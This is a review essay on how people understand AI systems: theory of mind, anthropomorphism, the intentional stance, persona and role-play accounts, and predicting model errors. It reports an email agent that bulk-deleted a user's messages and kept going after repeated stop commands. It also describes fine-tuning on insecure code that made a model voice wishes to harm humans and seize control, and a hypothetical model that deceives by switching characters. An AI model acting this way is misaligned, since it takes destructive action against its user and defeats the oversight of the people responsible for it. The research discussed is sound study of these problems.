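# Mutual understanding between people and AI: learning how AI reasons, and designing AI to be comprehensible

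## What it means to understand an AI system

People who work with an AI system need some idea of what it will do. Most begin by treating it like a person, expecting it to remember an instruction and to find hard what people find hard. These expectations sometimes hold, but they can also be badly wrong. Research on mutual understanding between people and AI studies these failures and what might prevent them. People could learn how a particular system reasons, or developers could build the system so that its users can follow and predict it. Psychologists, roboticists and researchers in human–computer interaction have all worked on the subject, and they disagree about how much understanding people need.

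A case from February 2026 illustrates the problem. Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, was testing OpenClaw, an AI agent that manages its user's email and calendar. On a small test inbox, it suggested what to archive or delete and waited for her approval, as she had asked. When she gave it the same task on her real inbox, it began to delete messages in bulk. Her posts and a screenshot of the exchange, reproduced in Willison (2026), show that over three minutes she asked the agent what it was doing and told it three times to stop, while it went on issuing commands. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

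According to Yue, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, a step in which an agent condenses the earlier conversation to make room for new text, and the condensed version no longer contained her instruction to wait. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she called it a "rookie mistake". Her explanation does not cover the later messages, which also had no effect, but it does show how an expectation that holds for people failed for the agent. A human assistant who waits for approval with a small mailbox will wait with a large one, because the size of a mailbox doesn't affect whether a person remembers what the boss just said. On Yue's account, the agent was working from text that no longer contained her rule, although the OECD record describes it as "ignoring" the rule, as one would say of a disobedient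 employee.

### The basic terms

Theory of mind is the ordinary way people predict one another. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, a draft review of the field by van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), describes it as making sense of observable behaviour by reasoning about unobservable beliefs, desires and intentions. The idea goes back to debates in philosophy and animal behaviour in the 1970s.

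How people understand other minds is still in dispute. Pafla, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Common Ground*, describe three accounts. According to "theory theory", people hold something like a scientific theory of other minds, with general rules that link what others see to what they think and do, and they revise it as evidence comes in. According to simulation theory, people imagine themselves in the other's place and attribute the result to the other. According to perception theory, people can see the grief in a face without having to infer it. The choice between these accounts matters for AI because a simulation runs on the simulator's own mind and can only be as good as the resemblance between the two minds, while a theory built from evidence does not depend on resemblance, at least in principle. Pafla and colleagues lean towards perception theory, which ties understanding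 to a shared bodily and social life, and they conclude that people and AI systems would have to negotiate shared references as a basis for a theory of mind between them.

A mental model is a person's idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. It need not attribute beliefs or desires to the system. For example, a driver's idea of how a car brakes on ice is a mental model. Drawing on earlier work, Wang and Goel (2024) note in *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* that a mental model of an AI agent can include its general behaviour, its knowledge and how it acts at a particular moment.

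Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings, intentions or a human way of thinking, to something nonhuman. It can be harmless, as when someone names a car. It becomes a problem when it involves projection, which means predicting what an AI system will do well or choose based on what people in general, or the person making the prediction, would find easy or choose. Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that two parties share and know they share.

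### Why people start from the human template

Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010), in *Social Cognition Unbound*, trace anthropomorphism to three factors. The first, elicited agent knowledge, is whatever comes to mind first when a person reasons about something unfamiliar. People default to what they know about themselves because that knowledge is rich and forms early in life. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, which restates the theory for robots, a human shape, a voice, gestures or apparent membership of one's own group can make this knowledge more accessible. The second factor, effectance motivation, is the wish to deal competently with one's surroundings, which includes understanding a strange thing now and predicting it later. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, propose that people anthropomorphise partly to satisfy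 this wish. The third, sociality motivation, is the wish for social contact, which a humanlike partner can partly meet.

All three factors apply to chatbots. They write fluent prose, their workings are obscure to the people who rely on them, and they are always available to talk to. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that researchers who assess general AI are also at risk of anthropomorphising it, because success in that field has to look human-like. The second factor, uncertainty about how a system works, makes people more inclined to understand it by analogy with humans, so they will tend to rely on that analogy most where they have had the least chance to check whether it holds.

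Older experiments on computers point the same way, though less firmly than their fame suggests. Reeves and Nass (1996) asked people to evaluate a computer's performance. People answered more favourably when that computer asked the questions than when a different computer did, much as people are polite to someone who asks about his own work. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises related experiments in which people returned a computer's politeness and favoured a computer on their own team, even while denying that a computer deserved such treatment. But Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original study and found that people no longer behave this way towards desktop computers. She suggests the effect may hold only for new technology. In the experiments of *One size fits all?*, people did not show robots the same consideration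 they showed humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to robots.

Chatbots may be different. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a study that reports an egocentric bias in how people talk to language models, gives two reasons to expect the effect with chatbots: they are still new, and their social cues are more advanced than a desktop computer's. This is a reasonable guess, but the early experiments cannot confirm it because they typically used single sessions with machines that followed fixed rules, while many current assistants adapt to the user and keep a history.

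The human template works between people in large part because they have common ground. Humans have the same biology and senses, they all need food and water, and each knows that the others do too. They differ in belief and temperament, but they share these basics, so they seldom have to reason about each other's minds in any detail. In an example from van der Meulen and colleagues, a coworker in a hot office asks you to open the window, and you get up without a thought. You start to wonder why they asked only when you notice that they sit nearer to the window than you do. Most daily dealings follow such scripts until something goes wrong. Dealings with an AI system can seem to follow the script just as smoothly, and Yue's trial on the test inbox gave her nothing to wonder about.

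### What a system does and what produces it

Discussions of AI often conflate the behavioural level, what an agent does, with the mechanistic level, what produces that behaviour. Van der Meulen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a man who opens a door for a colleague. He may have worked out what she wants and decided to stay in her good graces, or he may open doors out of habit. An observer cannot tell which, because his behaviour is the same in both cases. Only the first involves theory of mind at the mechanistic level.

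Good prediction does not require a model of anyone's mind. One review mentions Maia, a chess program that learned from human games. In positions with several sensible moves, it predicts the human player's choice about half the time without reasoning about what the player is thinking. Another program learned from records of people playing Coloured Trails, a negotiation game, and did about as well as an earlier one that reasoned explicitly about the other player's beliefs. Both programs are old by the standards of the field, but they are enough to establish the point, and stronger models would not change it.

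The usual test of whether someone understands an AI system is whether they can predict what it will do. Users cannot observe its beliefs or intentions, and few can inspect its mechanism, but anyone can compare a prediction with what happened. Users also need predictions to decide whether to give the system a task and how closely to watch it, and feeling that they understand the system is not enough for that.

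The OpenClaw case shows a weakness in the test. Yue's forecasts were correct while she used the small inbox, but they relied on a regularity in the agent's behaviour that ended when the conversation grew too long. If she had known that long inputs trigger compaction and that compaction can lose instructions, she could have predicted where the regularity was likely to end. A serious test should therefore require people to predict cases unlike the ones they have already seen, and in particular to locate the error boundary, the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong.

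### The argument from unlike minds

Van der Meulen and colleagues begin their case for special measures with AI by citing evidence about people. According to the "double empathy problem," autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other, but less trouble understanding members of their own group. This account rivals psychologists' long-held view that autistic people lack theory of mind. Culture has a similar influence. People interpret a story about false beliefs faster and more accurately when its characters and objects come from their own culture. Those who grew up with more than one culture are better at reading people from other cultures, though people with a single culture seem to read their own better. Across these findings, theory of mind is more accurate when people are more alike, and experience with people unlike oneself partly compensates for the differences.

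AI systems differ from us more than any group of people does. They lack human senses and needs, and their "brain" is very different from ours. For narrow tasks, developers can define the domain so that the person and the system reason about the same states of affairs. For general-purpose AI, the paper places a solution "further on the horizon". People tend to overlook how different these systems are. They readily attribute minds to their pets, perceive a robot with human speech patterns as more human, and assume that a robot that looks human is more intelligent. The paper advises developers not to fake human likeness, because a system that seems human but cannot check whether it and its user understand each other will lead the user into false assumptions, even if its human manner raises trust.

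This leaves two options. People can develop what the paper calls a theory of AI mind, a learned understanding of how a particular AI system reasons, where it succeeds and how it fails. Developers would have to help by explaining how the system perceives the world and gets from its beliefs to its behaviour, and the system would have to make clear what it intends and how it interprets the user. Alternatively, developers can make the system human-like, so that people can apply what they already know about other people. The paper calls this "a far trickier solution" because it requires a thorough understanding of how to emulate the human brain.

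The paper argues by analogy, using evidence about groups of people. The step from people to AI is especially open to challenge because language models, though they have no bodies, learned from an enormous amount of human writing. That writing contains much of what people take for granted about each other. The paper acknowledges that models absorb descriptions of social life this way, but argues that knowledge from text is probably less firmly grounded than knowledge from experience. That may be right, but only measurement can settle whether the looser grounding leads users to wrong predictions, and how often.

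The second course is also narrower than it has to be. Developers can aim for comprehensible behaviour without copying the human brain. Behaviour is comprehensible if the people working with a system can follow and predict it. A traffic light, for example, is easy to predict but is nothing like a person.

### Mutual theory of mind

AI systems also model their users. Wang and Goel use the term "mutual theory of mind" for when a person and an AI system each model the other and revise that model through feedback. Their framework has three elements. Interpretation is each party's picture of what is on the other's mind, which can include how the other sees them. Feedback is what each party says or does based on that picture. For instance, someone who thinks a chatbot cannot handle complex language will give it simpler commands. Mutuality means that interpretation and feedback shape each other,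 so an error on one side can produce an error on the other.

The framework also has three stages. One of Wang and Goel's settings, an agent that introduces students in an online course to one another, can illustrate them. In construction, the agent reads a student's self-introduction and infers, for example, that she wants a study partner in her time zone. In recognition, she sees the agent's suggestion, works out from it what the agent inferred she wanted, and forms a view of what the agent can infer. In revision, she tells the agent that shared interests matter more to her, and it updates its estimate. Wang and Goel consider it crucial that the agent also tells her about the update, since otherwise her picture of the agent would be out of date.

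They tested part of this with a virtual teaching assistant that answered questions in a class forum for ten weeks. About 376 students had enrolled, and the researchers regularly asked them to rate how humanlike, intelligent and likeable the assistant seemed. Wordier questions were associated with lower ratings, while questions that were more readable, more positive, more varied or better adapted to the assistant's replies were associated with higher ones. A system could therefore estimate from wording alone how its users see it. The study first appeared in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots, which have far more text from each user to draw on. It also measured students' impressions rather than their understanding, and a student who finds an assistant intelligent may still predict its answers poorly.

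An AI system can get better at modelling its user without the user understanding the system any better. AI-ALOE's *ToMinHAI 2024*, the summary of a workshop on theory of mind in human–AI interaction, describes a fictional scenario in which an agent models its user so well that he comes to depend on it completely and then uses it in a field outside its knowledge.

Some researchers object to the vocabulary. In *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) argue that people who credit an AI system with a theory of mind are describing behavioural prediction, with no genuine mental states behind it. In their view, people understand AI by anthropomorphising it, while the system builds a statistical model of the person, and using the same name for both hides how different they are. They would keep the mutual framework but use it to study how people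 and systems adapt to each other in actual work. They cite a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which giving an agent theory-of-mind abilities made no significant difference to a team's performance, whereas improving the person's understanding of the agent mattered. The agents in that experiment were much weaker than today's, so the first finding may not hold for newer ones.

The objection is strong against the claim that AI systems have beliefs. It is much weaker against the idea of a theory of AI mind, because the user's aim is to predict behaviour. "Mind" can mean whatever inside the system produces its successes and failures. But the word also encourages the anthropomorphism that learning about the system should correct. According to the AI-ALOE summary, researchers have not yet agreed on what a theory of mind is for AI systems.

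### Four views and four questions

Some researchers think people can keep understanding AI in human terms, because describing systems as having goals and reasons predicts their behavior well enough. Others want people to learn how AI reasons, system by system if necessary. A third group thinks developers should design AI to be comprehensible. A fourth thinks tested reliability matters more than understanding. On this view, users don't need to know how a system works if trials have established how often it fails and under what conditions.

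Much of the disagreement is over factual questions. One is whether human expectations mislead people about AI. If the errors are small, there is much less reason to teach people how AI reasons or to redesign AI to be comprehensible. Another is whether people can learn to predict an AI system, and whether what they learn still holds after the developer replaces the model. A third is whether comprehensible behaviour improves the work that people and AI systems do together, and how much it reduces the system's performance. The last is whether a system's explanations are faithful, meaning that they report what actually produced its answer. These explanations include the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. An explanation that is merely plausible could make users more confident without helping them predict what the system will do next.

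## The view that AI can be understood in human terms

People can use theory of mind on one another without knowing anything about brains, and some researchers think people should use it on AI too. Their case requires only that reasoning about a chatbot's beliefs and goals predicts its behaviour better than anything else an ordinary user could try, not that the chatbot feels or thinks as a person does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the general argument long before language models existed. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have added an argument that applies specifically to language models.

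### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, people predict from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what a hot burner will do to a pot. In the design stance, they ignore the materials and assume the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell from the face of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. When people cannot work out even the design, they can adopt the intentional stance.

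People who take Dennett's intentional stance first decide to treat the system as a rational agent. Next they work out what beliefs, and then what desires, it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, they predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett says they should credit the system with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from someone the system had reason to trust. They should assume perfect rationality at first and lower the standard as circumstances require.

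In one of Dennett's examples, a chess player who knows nothing about a computer's program can predict that the computer will not take her knight, because it "knows" that the capture would lead to the loss of its rook and "wants" to avoid that. Usually the prediction is less exact. Of the very many legal moves, perhaps half a dozen have any merit, and she can expect the computer to choose one of those without knowing which. Similarly, it is often easy to predict which side a politician will take in a speech, though nobody can predict the exact words.

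The intentional stance can be misused. Dennett imagines crediting the lectern in a lecture room with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that. The stance is worth adopting only if it lets people make predictions they could not otherwise make, and when it stops working they have to use another. For example, they need physics to predict what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do.

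Large language models are good candidates for the intentional stance because the alternatives are impractical. No user can calculate a model's answer from its billions of numerical weights. The design stance is little help because developers choose how to train a model but do not write the rules it follows in conversation. Shanahan (2024), though a critic of human terms, points out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that it is easier to say that ChatGPT "thinks" a colleague wrote some paper than to say that its weights predispose it to emit one string in response to another.

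The intentional stance differs from projection, though it is easy to slip from one into the other. A user who projects asks what she would believe in the system's place, while one who follows Dennett's rule asks what the system ought to believe given the information available to it. The rule correctly predicts how the OpenClaw agent behaved after compaction, since an agent with the goal of clearing an inbox and no instruction to wait has no reason to hold back. It is worse at predicting how the agent responded to Yue's later messages, because a rational assistant would have stopped at the first one it received.

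According to the essay *Grokking the intentional stance*, to predict how a system will behave in new situations, people need assumptions about its architecture and about what its training inclines it to learn, because beliefs and desires that fit its past behaviour are not enough. When people predict each other, common ground supplies many of the assumptions they need, but with an AI system they need another source for them.

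Philosophers also disagree about whether the beliefs that the intentional stance attributes to a system are real, though users get the same predictions either way. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the fullest sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, September 2026), an overview of the research, presents the stance more modestly, as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature.

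### The persona argument

Dennett's argument would apply just as well to an AI system that had never encountered human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect human terms to work for language models in particular. The paper names this idea and collects the evidence, but does not claim the idea is original. Several researchers had discussed it before.

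Marks and colleagues base their account on the two phases of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict how a text continues. One of their sample texts is about Linda, who wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too. To continue a story like this, a model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. By the end of pre-training it can simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. In post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. According to this account, post-training mainly selects and refines one character that the model can already simulate. If so, a user is dealing with something like a character in a story and can predict its behaviour from its traits.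 Marks and colleagues recommend describing this character in human terms but are wary of applying those terms to the network that generates it.

Some of their most striking evidence comes from narrow training that had broad effects. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple coding tasks. The model then also expressed desires to harm humans and take over the world, although the training examples had no apparent connection with either. This makes more sense if training teaches the model what sort of character the Assistant is, and not only how to reproduce a certain kind of code, because a programmer who slips security holes into a client's software is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant were living in the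 nineteenth century.

Descriptions of a character can have a similar effect. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Assistants also act like human characters in ways that their developers had no obvious reason to encourage. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short public version of the account, reports that Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. This complicates the argument of Yin and colleagues that AI errors come from cases a system's training does not cover and never from desire overriding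 logic, as human errors can. They may be right that Gemini had no emotions, but someone watching it play could still have treated the panicky text as a warning of bad moves, just as with a human player.

Evidence also comes from inside the models. Researchers studied versions of GPT-4o that had become malicious after narrow training, and found increased activity in an internal feature that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. They could strengthen or suppress the bad behaviour by adjusting this feature. Marks and colleagues caution that features a model keeps from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than features it acquires later, so the known examples may make models appear to reuse more of what they learned in pre-training than they do.

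Most of this evidence consists of strange results that the persona account explained only afterwards, which is easier than predicting them. The people who report that the account has helped them predict how AI assistants behave are Anthropic researchers, who know these systems far better than most users do. Still, any rival account has to explain why training a model to write bad code changes what it says about humanity, and the idea that models only match surface patterns does not explain this.

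### Predicting a role

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, had earlier described chatbots in much the same way, but they offered the description as an "antidote to anthropomorphism". They suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a part, so that people can still say it "knows" or "wants" something, as long as they are talking about the part. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the network itself has no beliefs or goals, and that there is no true voice behind the parts it plays.

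Keeping in mind that a model is playing a role can improve predictions of what it will say. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it cannot look up the result or the date. A knowledgeable and honest person who was asked to name the champions would either know or admit to not knowing. The model may confidently name France, the 2018 winner, because it is playing a knowledgeable person in 2018.

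But the role may be less settled than it seems. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, rather than choosing an object at the start as a person would. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character works in a similar way. Many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and each exchange narrows the range. They compare the chatbot to an improvising actor whom a user can lead, deliberately or not, into a part the developers never intended.

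Their paper is about base models, which have been through pre-training only. Post-training gives current assistants a steadier character. Many current models also write hidden notes before they answer. A model could record its object there, a remedy the paper mentions, if the system keeps the notes from one turn to the next.

Those who favour human terms can reply that a role is predictable too. An audience can expect an improviser playing a miser to argue over the bill, however generous he is in private. Shanahan and colleagues largely agree, saying that thinking in terms of role-play helps people predict and control these systems. Shanahan goes further in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024). He writes that "there is little to distinguish role play from authenticity" in the narrow context of an assistant that plans for its user and uses tools, because it can send real emails and make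 real purchases.

The reply works only while the role stays the same, and there is some evidence that it drifts. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which certain kinds of conversation, including emotional ones, moved models away from the internal state associated with the Assistant, and their behaviour became less like the Assistant's. Freire and colleagues cite findings that the values a model expresses can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and that its moral judgements can be inconsistent across cases. A user therefore has more reason to rely on the character in a routine exchange than in a long, emotional one.

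Shanahan also has doubts about applying the word "belief" to AI. For Shanahan, the word belongs in situations where people find something out and adjust what they say and do. Someone asked whether a pot is full of water, for example, can look inside and report back. A chatbot confined to text cannot take part in such situations. One that accepts images, retrieves web pages or runs code comes closer, and one that controls a robot comes closer still.

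Dennett makes a similar point about thermostats. It makes little sense to say that a simple thermostat has beliefs about heat, because the same device could control the water level in a tank. If engineers gave it more ways to learn about the room and act on it, it would fit fewer and fewer other jobs, and it would become more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about the room. By either standard, human terms suit an agent that reads and deletes email better than they suit the text-only chatbots of a few years ago. Shanahan still urges caution, because the inner workings of these systems are very different from those of people.

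### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. Understanding the character would then offer no protection if the network stopped playing it. At the other extreme, the network is a neutral engine, like an operating system, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.

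An intermediate possibility is that the network has a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate a liar, or it might learn to switch from a character with knowledge up to 2025 to one whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system would be deceptive even though neither character lied, and a user who looked for signs of dishonesty in the character would find none.

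Marks and colleagues also report an experiment in which the Assistant's preferences appeared outside its own replies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If the coin landed heads, the user would give the model a probability puzzle, a kind of task it tends to prefer. If it landed tails, the user would ask for help with poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. A pure simulator of text would not be expected to favour either side of a fair coin. Perhaps the network has acquired preferences of its own, or perhaps the Assistant's traits affect other text it writes. The researchers do not think the experiment settles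 the question.

The account could also become less accurate as post-training grows, because more post-training gives a model more opportunity to learn behaviour that no character in human writing displays. Marks and colleagues say the account's predictions did not seem to get worse during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive impression and did not measure it.

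### Describing one capacity at a time

Freire and colleagues think people are too quick to infer what kind of mind a system has from what it produces. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for this, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They accept that mental vocabulary can be a useful shorthand, but they want descriptions to name a specific capacity and to rest on evidence for it. For example, if a chatbot writes well about grief, people should conclude that it can write well about grief, and treat whether it understands grief as a separate question.

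Their advice matters for prediction because human abilities tend to occur together. We can safely assume that someone who can explain a difficult theorem can also compare two decimals. But language models with advanced mathematical abilities have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A user who infers one ability from another, as one would with a person, can be badly wrong. A list of demonstrated capacities, however, is little help with a request unlike anything people have tested, and then the character may be the user's only guide.

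Too much caution can also mislead. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that human-centred bias can lead people to credit a system with an ability because its output looks human, but also to wrongly deny it an ability because it exercises that ability in a non-human way. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation. People could easily have assumed that a model trained only on lists of moves could not keep track of a board. Freire and colleagues add that such representations do not establish understanding in the human sense, but someone who only wants to predict the model's moves does not need to settle that question.

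Users can make the same mistake in ordinary work. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may decide that it is useless for mathematics, because a person who failed at something so easy probably would be.

### A forecast that succeeds and one that fails

Further training on insecure code affects a chatbot differently depending on whether users asked for the code to be insecure. If the training examples show users asking for ordinary code and the Assistant inserting vulnerabilities without telling them, the model becomes broadly malicious. If the users ask for insecure code, training on the same code does not have this effect. Someone could predict the difference by asking what sort of person would give these answers, since sabotaging a client's code is malicious and supplying flawed code on request is cooperative. Someone who looked only at the code would expect both sets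 of examples to have much the same effect. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

In an example from Marks and colleagues, a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model checked the sum in its chain of thought and found it correct, but told the user that the equation was incorrect, then reversed itself in the next line and apologised. The researchers attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. Anyone reasoning in human terms would have confidently predicted a yes, because the Assistant is helpful, knows arithmetic and has no motive to deceive.

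In the coding case, the result depends on what an action shows about someone's motives. Human writing contains many examples of people whose conduct in one matter shows what they are like in others, and both the model and the forecaster have learned from such examples. In the arithmetic case, the Assistant has every reason to say yes. Its wrong answer comes from a quirk in the network rather than from any motive, and knowledge of people would not help anyone foresee it.

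Marks and colleagues think the persona account can accommodate errors like this. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have been trying to portray the character well but believed the same thing. Similarly, they suggest, the network is trying to portray a competent Assistant and failing. Their account predicts human-like intentions, but the network's abilities limit how well it carries them out.

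This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test. If researchers can attribute every inhuman error to poor execution, hardly any error will count as evidence against the account, and users cannot use it to predict where the next one will occur. Thinking in human terms may still give them a good idea of what an assistant will try to do.

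## The view that people should learn how AI reasons

People who favour a theory of AI mind think users should learn the tendencies of the systems they work with, instead of relying on what they know about people. For example, someone who knew about Claude Haiku 4.5's bias towards "no" could have predicted its wrong answer about 3 + 5.

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) made this case in *It Takes Two to Tango*, years before chatbots became popular. They complained that AI research had mostly tried to improve teamwork by making the machine more accurate, more human-like and better at reading people's intentions. They argued that theory of mind "must go both ways", because someone working with an imperfect system needs a sense of its strengths, weaknesses and quirks, though not its internal workings, to judge when to trust it.

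Their example was a program, nicknamed Vicki, that answered questions about pictures. It chose every answer from a fixed list of 1,000 and had been trained only on questions that suited the picture. If someone asked about the colour of a woman's shirt and the picture showed no woman, Vicki could not point this out and had to answer anyway. It had no mechanism for counting, so it often answered "2" to questions that began "How many". A person who heard it name a colour would naturally assume that it had detected a shirt, unless they knew how it behaved.

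Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed two tests of this familiarity. People see a picture and a question, then guess either whether Vicki will answer correctly or exactly what it will say. Guessing the exact answer is harder, because people have to know how Vicki goes wrong as well as when. Seeing 50 examples of its behaviour was enough to improve laypeople's predictions.

### Reasoning from the training task

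Vicki had one narrow job, so a user could learn its habits one at a time. That would take far too long with a language model, which people ask to do almost anything. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, suggest working out a model's habits from the task its developers trained it to do. Biologists often use this method. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds and retrieves them months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried food. Someone who knew how the two birds live could have predicted this without examining their brains.

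Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues therefore expect a model to do better when the task is common in such text, when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely. They expect this even in tasks where probability should make no difference.

One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online, where people use it to hide spoilers, while a shift of 12 is rare. A person who can decode one can decode the other in the same way. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly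 multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

The prediction about likely answers follows from Bayes' rule. A model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In decoding, P(input | output) is the probability that a particular sentence would produce this coded text, and P(output) is how common that sentence is in general. Only one sentence fits the code, so a perfect decoder would give every other sentence a P(input | output) of zero, and it would not matter how common any of them was. But suppose a model's imperfect estimates are 0.6 for the correct sentence, which is unusual, and 0.01 for a wrong but ordinary one. If the ordinary sentence is a thousand times more common, the product of its two probabilities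 is about 17 times larger, and the model writes the wrong sentence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

GPT-4 did behave this way. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When the researchers asked it to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. They conclude that some cases of these tasks are harder for language models than others, not that the models are incapable of the tasks. A user could have guessed which cases would be harder.

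### Whether the predictions still hold

Developers train models newer than GPT-4 heavily on solving problems as well as on predicting text. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. However, o1 had much less trouble with rare tasks than earlier models had. For example, it was almost perfect at making acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first. The difference between common and rare tasks reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the same letter. They concluded that people who reason about a model from its training have to consider every kind of training it has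 had.

Some of the best evidence on models from 2026 comes from programming languages that hardly anyone uses. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave 80 problems to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of five obscure languages, even with the documentation. One of these languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and the code-sharing site GitHub lists about 340 times as many projects for Python. This test is less clean than the ciphers, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose and a human programmer would struggle with them too, whereas a shift of 12 is no more complex than a shift of 13.

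The gap was also much smaller when models could use tools. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let AI agents edit files and run their code before submitting it. GPT-5.4 then solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64. The models often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. When the researchers prohibited this, GPT-5.4 solved only 29 problems and Opus 4.6 only 27.

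Reasoning from the training task still partly works here, since the agents did best when they could turn a rare task into a common one. But a user who knew only that language models struggle with rare languages would have wrongly predicted failure. She would also have needed to know whether the system could run code and how it would probably use that ability.

### Memory, wording and familiar questions

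A theory of AI mind also has to cover what information the system can use. A chatbot works from its context window, the limited amount of conversation and other material it can process at once. In *AI Personality (4 of 4)*, Dasey (2025) lists habits students should learn to expect from chatbots. A chatbot may lose the early part of a long conversation, contradict something it wrote a few replies earlier, or agree too readily with a user's premises. Dasey, a consultant who writes about AI in education, offers no measurements, and these habits vary between products. But Yue's inbox agent is an example of the harm that losing early text can cause, and a tendency to agree is unsurprising in a system whose post-training rewards replies that people rate highly.

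The text surrounding a question can also affect how well a model reasons about it. In a small study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. When the prompt contained only the question and instructions for structured reasoning, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. When the researchers placed the same instructions inside longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another. The study covers only one question and one model, but it points to a difficulty for users of commercial products, who often cannot see the instructions that developers have added to their own.

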